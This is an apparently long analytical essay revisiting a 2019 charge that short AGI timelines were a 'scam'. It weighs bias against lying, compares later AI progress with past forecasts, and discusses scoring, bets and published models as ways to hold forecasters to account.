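The commenter came slightly closer to Taylor's position by counting the second case as a lie, even though the speaker never consciously decided to deceive anyone. The commenter thought Taylor meant to accuse people of the third case, but that most people with short timelines belonged in the fourth.

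Asking forecasters in private would expose those who don't believe their public forecasts. It is much harder to tell wishful forecasters from careful ones, since both give the same date in private as in public. Somebody would have to go through the estimate with them and check whether the errors were all in the same direction.

Courts don't always excuse people who claim not to have known. Taylor gave the example of a man who sells a useless chemical as a cure, has enough information to know that it won't work, and tells the judge that he wasn't conscious of this at the time. She didn't think any serious court would accept the excuse. Another commenter said the legal phrase was "knew or should have known". A third, who had been to law school, added that the American False Claims Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, and that New York's Martin Act lets the state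 pursue some securities fraud without proving intent.

Taylor's broad sense of fraud therefore has some precedent, but it is hard to apply to AGI. The seller could have found out that his chemical didn't work, whereas nobody in 2019 could have found out that AGI was more than 20 years away. The most a critic could say was that forecasters should have known their evidence didn't justify their confidence. One participant proposed asking whether a person had been demonstrably negligent in their reasoning instead of whether they had lied, but admitted that rules for this would be difficult to write.

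### Misleading people without lying

The narrow definition also leaves out much deliberate deception. In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, Alexander defended his narrow definition of lying by looking for some of the most deceptive news stories he could find. One was a Fox News report headlined with Senator Rand Paul's claim of statistical fraud in states that Donald Trump had lost. The headline was true, since Paul had made the claim, but Fox didn't challenge him or give his critics equal prominence. A reader who saw no false sentences could still come away believing that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election.

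Davis discussed similar cases in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think*, including the phrase "everybody knows". People often use it to invent a consensus, or to silence someone who is telling the facts to people who don't know them. Even Davis found it odd to call this a lie. If someone at a party says that everybody knows AGI is coming soon, a newcomer may think the experts agree, although the speaker was only describing a few friends.

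Another essay, *on lies and liars*, goes further than Taylor did. It defines liars as people who predictably leave others more wrong over time, even if their individual statements can be defended as technically true. The label describes behaviour in a particular setting, because someone may mislead people while working for one company and stop after leaving. Applying the definition doesn't require guessing at motives, but it does require a record of how often a person's listeners turned out to be wrong, and in 2019 no such record existed for 20-year forecasts.

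### The swindle that nobody minded

Davis had also tested his own reaction to Taylor's title, which was that she had stretched the word "scam". In the comments on her essay, he asked others who shared that reaction whether they felt the same about "The Two-Party Swindle". Eliezer Yudkowsky had published that essay in January 2008 as part of the series that taught many LessWrong users how to reason. It argues that voters for the two American parties have more in common with one another than with the politicians they vote for, yet support those politicians fanatically and treat criticism of them as treason. Like "scam", the word "swindle" normally implies a deliberate deceiver.

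Oliver Habryka, who helped run LessWrong, gave what he called a gut reaction. Yudkowsky's title also made him slightly uncomfortable, but much less so. "Swindle" seemed milder to him, partly because he rarely heard the word.

The words are nearly synonyms, so their strength probably explains only part of the difference. Yudkowsky was writing about national politics, and nobody on the forum stood to lose a job or a donation over it, whereas Taylor was writing about colleagues and the organisations that paid them. If readers tolerated a loose word for distant politicians but rejected it for their friends, they were doing what Alexander had predicted people would do with the wide definition of "lie". But they also had a better reason to object. When the people accused are few and easy to guess, readers might act on the charge, so they need to know whether it is dishonesty or bias.

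### Good faith towards people, suspicion towards the average

In July 2019 Ben Hoffman, a writer who often criticised effective altruism, distinguished alarm about individuals from critique of systems, which offered a way to keep Taylor's criticism severe without accusing anyone in particular. He argued that loudly accusing someone of blatant lying works well against a rare bad actor but badly against a pattern that most people take part in. Each accusation suggests that the person named is an exception and everyone else is fine, and after enough accusations people stop listening.

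Hoffman's example was the television in his childhood home. Highly paid experts used its advertisements to try to sell him unhealthy, addictive food. He wrote that parents who are told television is bad for children feel vaguely guilty and carry on, because everybody already knows it. Warning them that the advertisers are out to get their family may only make them paranoid. He wished his parents had worked out a shared understanding of the problem with each other, their friends and their children before doing anything about it.

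Taylor's essay criticized a system, but its title suggested individual wrongdoing. Ray Arnold, who had written up Critch's advice, explained why a writer might do this. People get angry at Carl or at you if you say "Carl lied!", but they shrug if you say he is making a motivated error, because everybody makes those. English has no short word for self-deception that is serious enough to act on, so people use "lie".

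Arnold also described a friend, whom he called Bob, who was upset that nobody cared that Alice had "blatantly lied". Arnold persuaded him that she had believed what she said. Bob agreed, but kept complaining just as angrily about everyone's response to her, and Arnold had to ask him to stop for a minute and let the correction affect his other opinions. Someone who reads "scam" in Taylor's title and her disclaimers a few pages later may likewise accept the disclaimers without letting them affect their other opinions.

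Forecasters can change their minds more easily when others assume their errors are honest. A researcher who has been saying human-level AI is 15 years away and now thinks it is 40 can simply say so. If her critics have been calling the earlier date a scam, revising it looks like a confession, so she has a reason to stick to 15. Wei Dai, another forum user, argued that raising unconscious deception privately may be enough, because the person can correct the bias once they know about it. He also warned that unconscious deception is hard to tell from an innocent mistake, so punishing it will make many people feel unjustly treated, some of them rightly. Taylor doubted that a private word would have much lasting effect, since people who deceive themselves usually go on doing it.

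Dai tested Taylor's preferred norm by telling her that she might have an unconscious motive for a logical error in her comment, and asked whether she wanted people to say such things openly. She said yes, and added that he was right about her. This astonished another participant, who sometimes challenged close friends this way in private but thought that in a public argument it would favour whoever was more charismatic, because nobody can check what is going on in someone else's head. Taylor replied that an unsupported remark about motives wasn't an argument, but that banning such remarks would stop people from noticing something important. She also said that she was against shaming people and strongly in favour of forgiveness. She wanted an accurate account of what had happened, without punishment, though "scam" is a strange word for that purpose.

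Politeness can also make criticism easier to miss. Katja Grace's survey of 352 AI researchers offended nobody, but some of its readers probably missed its most important result. A commenter in these threads held it up as a more courteous and trustworthy way than Taylor's to show that experts' forecasts are biased. Taylor asked where in the paper there was a claim that experts were biased in any direction. Someone else pointed out that a hurried reader of the abstract could miss how badly the researchers' predictions contradicted one another. Grace herself had concluded that people should give experts' opinions about timelines much less weight, but the published discussion mostly gave reasons to take them seriously.

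A community can avoid much of this harm by judging each forecaster's sincerity separately from the reliability of the group's average. Suppose 50 people estimate when AGI will arrive, and each is typically off by 10 years in a random direction. Their average will typically be off by only about 1.4 years, because most of the errors cancel. If the same social pressure has also moved every estimate 10 years earlier, the average will be about 10 years too early, and asking 5,000 people under the same pressure won't correct it. All 50 may be sincere, but readers still have no reason to trust the average until they know what pressures the forecasters share.

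### Taylor's thesis without the word

Replacing "scam" with "systematic bias" leaves most of Taylor's essay intact. Her argument about incentives was already about bias, though the objection about pressures on the other side still applies. Her points about secrecy and the limits of a purely technical discussion are also unaffected, since neither depends on anyone being dishonest.

Evidence of bias doesn't support other parts of the accusation. Taylor's colleague had called the unnamed organisation's story a really good lie, which is a claim about what its staff knew. Nor does bias justify Taylor in calling the claim that AGI is near a "lie", because a biased estimate may be correct. A donor who discovers a scam stops paying and wants to know who ran it, but one who discovers a bias might read "15 years" as "perhaps 25" and still decide to give.

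The milder phrase does leave out part of what Taylor meant. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has a systematic bias, but its owner can simply subtract two degrees. Taylor was describing a bias that also discourages people from looking for it. In a related thread, a participant looking for a better word than "lie" proposed three conditions: the statement makes listeners' predictions worse, the speaker had the knowledge to avoid this, and the speaker will resist attempts to correct it. The third condition distinguishes Taylor's charge from an ordinary mistake, and "a bias that resists correction" would have expressed it without implying that anyone meant to deceive.

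Outsiders can partly check for this kind of resistance by watching how a group treats its critics. The evidence here is mixed. People had discouraged Taylor in private, but when she attacked the community's motives on its own forum, people who disagreed with her answered at length, and at least one of them later nominated her essay in the annual review.

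## Does later AI progress show who was right?

Later progress in AI can help show whether AGI was near in 2019. It is much weaker evidence about whether the people who said so had good reasons at the time, because a biased forecast can still come true.

Suppose 100 people in 2019 each predicted either an early or a late date for AGI. Half of them weighed the evidence for themselves and each had a 60 percent chance of being right. The other half copied their friends, who all said "early". If AGI does come early, all 50 copyists will have been right, but only about 30 of the careful forecasters. Anyone who looks for good judgment among those 80 people will mostly find copyists. A long record of predictions about separate events would reveal the copyists, because people who always say "early" are wrong whenever something comes late. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, so it can't provide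 such a record.

### What Taylor thought deep learning lacked

Taylor's essay left the technical case to Gary Marcus, but she gave some of her own views in the comments. She listed weaknesses of deep learning, including that it relies on the world staying stable. A network trained on last year's data doesn't account for what has changed since. This was also one of the ten concerns in Marcus's critique, along with deep learning's need for large amounts of data and its trouble with open-ended reasoning. Taylor also had in mind strategic action over about a month, long enough for plans to go wrong and need changing.

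Later progress has counted most against the doubts about reasoning. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cited a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such progress. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

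A sceptic could answer that these systems are more than the deep learning of 2018. Developers now reward models for successful attempts at a problem, give them extra computing time to work through it, and add software that lets them act as agents. These methods could count as the extensions that Yoshua Bengio called for. But this defence does little to support a forecast that AGI was far off, because the extensions came within about six years and neural networks are still at the centre of the systems.

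Length alone no longer stops AI systems from completing a task either, at least in programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 they would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction applied to tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. Strategic action in a business is harder to check, since a manager may not learn for months whether a decision was good.

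Taylor's point about a changing world has held up better. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that it was hard to get normal humanlike labour out of language models, and he put their lack of continual learning first among the reasons. An employee can usually learn from a mistake by the next day, but a model whose training has finished has to rely on notes. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still described models as struggling with complex real-world tasks. It cited attempts to measure the gap, including a real café and shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treated the difference between clean and messy work as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

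Taylor and Paul Christiano also discussed an estimate that training human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had taken games to learn Go. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself. By DeepMind's first account it played about 21 million games, so the estimate comes to more than 210 billion lifetimes, nearly twice the number of people who have ever lived.

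That comparison makes sense for a system that starts with nothing and learns by trial and error. Language models instead start with text in which people have already written down much of what they learned. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who heard and read 30,000 words a day for 70 years would take in fewer than 800 million, so Llama 3's training amounts to something like 15,000 lifetimes of language. Deep learning clearly needs a lot of data, but this is millions of times less than the estimate of 210 billion lifetimes. Llama 3 was well short of human level, and nobody knows how much training the remaining abilities will require, but AI has come a long way with far less than that estimate.

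Taylor does not seem to have changed her mind much. Some years after the essay, in a forum thread about whether to have children, she wrote that she did not expect superintelligence within 30 years. She defined it as AI that could build everything needed to run itself, grow quickly and take over the solar system, so she could be right even if AGI came much sooner. She also doubted that AI would entirely automate programming in that time. She thought it would have more trouble with jobs like sales, which depend on unwritten knowledge of relationships, and she noted the lack of good household robots for washing dishes.

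When someone asked Taylor to summarize her views, she pointed to two models from 2018. One used a list of major past insights in AI and a guess at what share of the necessary discoveries people had already made to calculate how long the rest would take. The other estimated what it would take to train an AGI by trial and error. Taylor warned that its result depended on how much harder real life is than Go, which was hard to estimate. With such models, readers can at least see which guess to argue about. She added that people who got their timelines by copying Eliezer Yudkowsky, or by copying others who had copied him, should find a better way to form beliefs.

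### Who expected too little

Sarah Constantin, who had agreed with much of Taylor's argument about incentives, returned to the comments six years later and wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. She thought AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" in 2019 that people drastically underrated it. But she also wrote that AGI might have been the wrong name for what was coming, and that some people had been very eager to reduce human thought to whatever machines could already do, and had made bad arguments in the process.

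Constantin was describing people who reached roughly the right conclusion partly through bad arguments. Her correction applies less directly to Taylor, who had never denied that narrow AI could change the world. Research funding also kept growing, rather than falling as Constantin had expected in 2019.

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and also found that they leaned towards caution. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median answers in one survey were mostly close to what happened. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath tests AI on extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro on programming, and Cybench on hacking.

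| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Survey median (Epoch AI) | 40.7% |
| Cybench score at the end of 2025 | Survey median (Epoch AI) | 20 percentage points higher than forecast |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, in August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
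| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

People who volunteer to predict benchmark scores probably follow AI closely, which may explain why that survey did well. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters and still underestimated progress on both tests in the table, but his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 looked too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

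In Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to err on the optimistic side, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18 would have done pretty well. The leaders had the strongest incentives to exaggerate, and this may well have had some effect, since their predicted dates were too early. But they also knew more than anyone else about their own systems. A listener who ignored them because of their motives would have ended up further from the truth than one who believed them and allowed for delays. Taylor's argument gives a reason to shift an interested party's date later, but not an estimate of how much later, and over these 18 months the right correction was small.

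The result may not carry over to the 2019 debate. Inside knowledge of this year's model helps much less in forecasting AGI 20 years ahead than in forecasting a test score a year ahead, and nobody will check the AGI forecast for a long time.

Training costs allow a comparison over a longer period, which came up in the 2025 dispute over Open Philanthropy's forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, published a report that predicted $1 billion training runs in 2025. In 2022 a group of superforecasters predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. In 2023 Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million, which was already above the superforecasters' figure for 2030.

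Open Philanthropy therefore forecast spending much more accurately than people with excellent general forecasting records and no stake in the subject. Yet Cotra's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, was 2050. Yudkowsky had told her that her premises were false and her timelines too long. Another participant in the dispute doubted that her date looked worse in hindsight than his own even-odds bet that the world would end by 2030, though neither date has arrived.

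### Forecasts that have not come due

The organisation in Taylor's story said that AGI would probably come within 20 years, which means by 2039 if it said so in 2019. Several other forecasts have earlier dates: the technology managers whom Edelman surveyed in 2018 put the singularity ten years away, in 2028, Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by the same year, and MIRI's vague 2017 statement concerned 2035.

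In Anthropic's best-known forecast, quoted under *The case for AGI by 2030*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. By 2025 people in the forum dispute understood the company's official expectation to be early 2027, which is only weeks away. Amodei had been careful about thresholds in a 2023 interview with Patel, where he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. That is a far easier test than doing a country's worth of research, so judging his accuracy requires first settling which test he meant.

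Forecasters in 2026 still disagree widely about how close AGI is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters' median year was 2047.

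The condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. The experts' estimates imply a roughly 20 percent overall chance of AGI by 2039 (25 percent multiplied by 80 percent). On the panel's figures, the claim that Taylor called a lie will probably turn out false, though it is far from absurd. But the definition is so demanding that a system that beat professionals in all but a few occupations would not meet it.

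The panel's forecasts have also been too slow before. In the same survey, the median expert and superforecaster predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80 percent success would take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a model that could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes.

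At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that unless companies deliberately slowed down, AI would probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the best human team without AI. The most optimistic of them had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Their earlier scenario, AI 2027, had predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

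The two groups are forecasting different things, because an AI that can replace AI researchers might not be able to replace lawyers and salespeople. But if AI replaces AI researchers in 2027, few people would expect it to take another 23 years to replace the others. Redwood Research falls between the two groups, having given a probability of a little under 30 percent to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. Short timelines look far more credible in December 2026 than they did in July 2019, but a well-informed forecaster could still think that 2039 is too soon.

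### The reasons people had in 2019

The main development after 2019 was that neural networks kept improving as companies made them larger and trained them on more data. A good 2019 argument that human-level AI was near would have included some reason to expect this.

MIRI's 2017 statement held up reasonably well. It cited growing investment, companies aiming at AGI and the success of AlphaGo, all of which turned out to matter. But these reasons could support many different dates for human-level AI, and none of them suggested that language models in particular would be important.

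Yudkowsky's case is more mixed. Later progress has supported his argument that nobody could rule out early AGI, and he had warned that experts who said "decades" were reporting a feeling. But he was wrong about the method. In 2023 he told the podcast host Lex Fridman that he had not thought "stacking more layers of transformers", the kind of network behind modern language models, would go all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected that approach to go. When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. Someone who had adopted a short timeline because they trusted Yudkowsky would have been right to take early AGI seriously, but would have had no good idea of how it might come about.

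Some evidence for scaling was already public. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, five months before Taylor's essay. Researchers had also begun to publish scaling laws, regular relationships between a network's error and the amount of data or computing power used to train it. One forum user later recalled knowing people who had followed this evidence, understood it and bet on it. According to another, Open Philanthropy's advisers made unusually large investment returns by betting on faster progress than the markets expected. Such bets are better evidence of sincere belief than written statements, though people tend to remember the successful ones.

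The same evidence also supported late dates for AGI. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Several people reasoned that if this went on, a single run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, which nobody could pay. They concluded that either AGI would arrive before then or progress would stall, and a stall seemed more likely to them. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer six months. Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies computing power by about 27 million, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 16,000. The sceptics' argument was sensible, but it relied on a doubling time that was too short, so the trend could last much longer than they had calculated.

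A year after Taylor's essay, most people who saw the evidence were still unimpressed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022) recalled that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, appeared in May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing". The consensus was that OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of computing power on moderately better test scores. Gwern disagreed and argued publicly that networks would keep gaining abilities as they grew, and two years later he judged that the argument had held up.

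LessWrong's users reviewed Taylor's essay after GPT-3 came out but almost two years before ChatGPT. They had new evidence about AI, but Ben Pace and orthonormal were still arguing about why Google and Microsoft had spent their money, a question that progress in language models couldn't settle. Oliver Habryka, however, thought that the public arguments had changed, and that Gwern had made a public case for short timelines by 2021.

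Habryka's remark supports both sides. If the strongest public case for early AGI came only after GPT-3, Taylor's readers were right in July 2019 to find the existing public arguments weak, and anyone highly confident of early AGI then was relying on something else. But the later case rested largely on published results, so Gwern's readers could check it without trusting him, and nobody had to reveal a secret recipe to make it.

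A few people at OpenAI probably did have the kind of private information that Taylor had thought unlikely, though nothing connects them to the organisation in her story. OpenAI published its main paper on scaling laws for language models in January 2020, six months after Taylor's essay, and its researchers had presumably seen some of the results earlier. Amodei was a co-author. If anybody at MIRI did take their timelines from him, as the disputed anonymous post had claimed, they were copying someone with unusually good information, but an outsider could not have distinguished that from ordinary herding.

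## What would hold a community to account for its forecasts?

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy and many effective altruists had expected AGI much too late, that they had reached this view by bad reasoning, and that it had controlled where the money went. Taylor thought money and loyalty made people say AGI was near, but Yudkowsky thought similar pressures had made a major funder say it was far away.

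### A funder accused of late dates

Yudkowsky's main evidence about dates was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, whose median forecast was 2050. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the funder's outlook was represented by her report and one by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent. He said they also told him that MIRI should expect decisions about its own funding to start from roughly those views.

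He called the staff "very earnest people" and did not accuse anyone of lying. He said they had failed at the hard problem of forming beliefs about dates "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends". This is close to Taylor's idea of unconscious deception.

Part of the disagreement was about what Cotra had predicted. Yudkowsky described her date as a median for AGI, but Matthew Barnett, another forum user, pointed out that she was forecasting transformative AI, which requires a tenfold speed-up in economic growth and could come well after AGI. Barnett's own median for Cotra's milestone was still about 2045.

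In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed with Yudkowsky's description of the funder's beliefs. The researcher wrote that if you had to give the organisation a single view in 2020, it would have been a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10 percent risk of ruin. But the researcher doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical work, because people usually prefer to prepare for early AGI, when they have more influence. Another commenter thought that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work that assumed shorter timelines and higher risks, citing a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who ran its AI work. Karnofsky gave AGI a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and said that he would otherwise have given the subject lower priority.

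Karnofsky also replied. In November 2021 he had published an estimate of a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least a 10 percent chance by 2036. By the time of the dispute he thought the chance was more than 50 percent by about 2031, so he accepted that his old forecast might count as a bad one. He also allowed that Open Philanthropy might have made some bad decisions, but argued that a poor forecast doesn't by itself show that its decisions were poor. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI was ten, five or three years away, and he had thought a 10 percent chance was more than enough to justify urgent work.

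None of this satisfied Yudkowsky, who had already said that conceding a 10 percent chance was part of the problem. He imagined someone trying to get passengers off a sinking ship while a man in an expensive suit announces a 10 percent chance that it will sink within a week. A commenter replied that the comparison failed because Open Philanthropy had been one of the main groups preparing for the ship to sink early.

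The best evidence against Yudkowsky's account of the funder's motives is the history of a report by Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, that implied much shorter timelines than Cotra's. Someone who had helped to build the model said that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year adding features and responding to feedback. The report was almost final before ChatGPT came out, which counts against a cynic's possible suspicion that the funder had held it back until two months after ChatGPT, when predicting early AGI had become more respectable. Staff were therefore developing a case for earlier dates while it was still unfashionable, though this doesn't show that the case influenced any grants.

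On balance, the replies weaken the claim that belief in late dates controlled the funding. They do less to weaken the claim that Open Philanthropy publicly lent its reputation to those dates, since Cotra's estimate was the best known and Davidson's appeared only in 2023. But most of the people who replied had worked for the funder, advised it or received its grants.

It is also unclear whose forecast anyone should have judged. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "no single institutional view exists" at the organisation about the risks of superintelligence. That probably describes a large staff accurately, but it means the organisation has no view that could turn out to be wrong.

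### Memory and records

Both sides relied heavily on memory. Yudkowsky recalled conversations, and his critics answered with phrases like "my sense is" and "I don't recall". One person had heard that Dario Amodei once predicted AGI by 2024 but couldn't find a source.

People corrected several of these memories by checking written records. Yudkowsky said that superforecasters had given AI a 1 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter looked up the published results and found the figure was at least 5 percent. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled that his colleague Toby Ord had expected AGI in 15 years when they discussed it in 2017. Ord still had his original estimate, which was 17 years.

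Ord's records were the most useful evidence in the dispute. In 2017 he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing how likely they thought AGI was by each date, without seeing one another's answers. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six of these counted as short timelines in the 2019 debate, which contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that effective altruists in Oxford expected AGI late.

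These are also the private estimates that people lacked when they argued about Taylor's essay. They support her impression that influential people expected AGI soon, at least at one institute. MacAskill remembered 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines. The earliest and latest medians were 55 years apart, which is evidence against everyone having copied the same answer. But the colleagues may have discussed the subject for months before drawing their curves separately, and eight people are a small sample. Ord thought the estimates had held up well, but the only median date that has passed, 2024, was too early.

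Some people had deliberately kept their views private. The researcher from the funded centre once asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, but the person declined to answer for fear that grantees would adopt the funder's opinion. This is a sensible precaution against information cascades, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check later. Ord's method avoids both problems because people can record their estimates separately and publish them once everyone has finished.

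### Scoring probabilities

If forecasters publish probabilities, other people can score their accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 60 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. The logarithmic score, a common method, takes the natural logarithm of the probability each person gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and more negative scores are worse.

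| | Forecaster who said 60% | Forecaster who said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the date | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| AGI does not arrive | −0.92 | −0.11 |

This rule discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 60 percent likely and reports that number can expect an average score of −0.67. Reporting 90 percent to sound more impressive lowers the expected score to −0.98, because the penalty for being wrong grows faster than the reward for being right.

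If AGI arrives by 2035, the first forecaster will score much better, but that won't prove that they were more skilful. Even if 60 percent was the best possible estimate, there was a 40 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by then and the worse forecaster would score better. If each forecaster gave their same probability for ten independent events, each with a true chance of 60 percent, the worse forecaster would score better only about 5 percent of the time. With 20 events, that falls to less than 1 percent.

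AGI can arrive only once, so forecasters have to be judged on intermediate milestones, such as test scores or the length of the tasks that AI can complete. These milestones aren't independent, so they provide less evidence of skill than their number suggests. One new training method can bring 20 of them forward at once and make everyone who happened to be optimistic that year look skilful.

Yudkowsky had given AI a 16 percent chance of winning gold at the Olympiad by 2025, and Paul Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, had given it 8 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Their logarithmic scores are −1.83 for Yudkowsky and −2.53 for Christiano, so Yudkowsky did better, though both thought the event unlikely. The superforecasters' 5 percent scores −3.00, but Yudkowsky had misremembered it as 1 percent, which would have scored −4.61. His error made their score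 look 1.61 worse, more than twice the 0.70 gap between him and Christiano.

Milestones are most useful when a forecaster says beforehand how they bear on AGI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considers whether AI will complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028. It argues that this is unlikely, and that even if it happened, there would probably not be enough time left to fully automate AI research by the date in question. It therefore lowers the probability of automation that early. It also considers whether the steady trend in 2025 should make automation by 2033 more likely, but argues that other evidence from that year outweighs the trend. Readers can dispute each step, and they know which result would have led to a different forecast.

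### What a bet can reveal

Betting makes exaggeration expensive, at least if the stakes matter to the people involved. The best-known bet in this community, between Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan on whether the world would end, was partly a loan, so it reveals little about how likely Yudkowsky thought that was.

Suppose the doubter pays the other bettor $100 in 2017 and gets back $200 in 2030 if people are still alive. This is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5 percent annual interest, so someone who would otherwise have to borrow at that rate could accept the bet without believing in the disaster at all. If they could borrow at 3 percent, they would repay only $147 on a $100 loan, and accepting the bet would make financial sense only if they put the chance of disaster above about 27 percent. An onlooker therefore has to know the bettor's finances to interpret the bet, and for small stakes the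 publicity may matter more than the money.

A participant in the LessWrong thread nevertheless used the bet as evidence of Yudkowsky's timeline. In December 2022 Yudkowsky also wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, in about 2028. The participant concluded that Yudkowsky's median was somewhere between 2028 and 2030, and that Cotra's forecast would look better than Yudkowsky's if AI capable of destroying humanity arrived after 2037. The participant admitted that the bet and the remark were both partly jokes, but thought it wrong to reward people for joking when others had written 100-page reports.

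Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". He is right that nobody should have to invent a number, but he had also told Cotra that her dates were too late, and saying which way someone else is wrong is itself a forecast, even if nobody can score it. Karnofsky complained that very few people had contradicted his 2021 probabilities with comparably specific ones that now looked better. If a community criticises only those who publish numbers, its members will learn to make vague forecasts instead.

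### Models that other people can change

Forecasters can also publish the calculation behind a date. Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, reduces that amount each year as methods improve, and calculates when somebody could afford it. She estimated the computation in six ways, based on comparisons such as what a human brain does in a lifetime or what all animal brains did over the course of evolution. Her middle estimates for 2020 ran from about 10<sup>28</sup> to about 10<sup>41</sup> calculations, a ten-trillion-fold range.

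With a range that wide, the date depends heavily on how much weight each estimate gets. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050, people were probably starting from an intuition and then looking for numbers to match it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this and said his own intuitions still played a central role, but he thought working with the model had changed them.

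Publishing a model doesn't prevent motivated reasoning, since a forecaster can adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want, but it lets other people see which inputs to question. For instance, Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years. A study she relied on had found that it halved every 16 months for one image-recognition task. She may have had good reasons to expect slower progress on a harder problem, but anyone can compare the two rates and calculate how much the choice changes her forecast.

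In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. They also published the forecasting models behind it. One co-author, Scott Alexander, had criticised Taylor's essay in 2019. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) called AI 2027 the most detailed public statement of the view that existing methods would soon lead to AGI.

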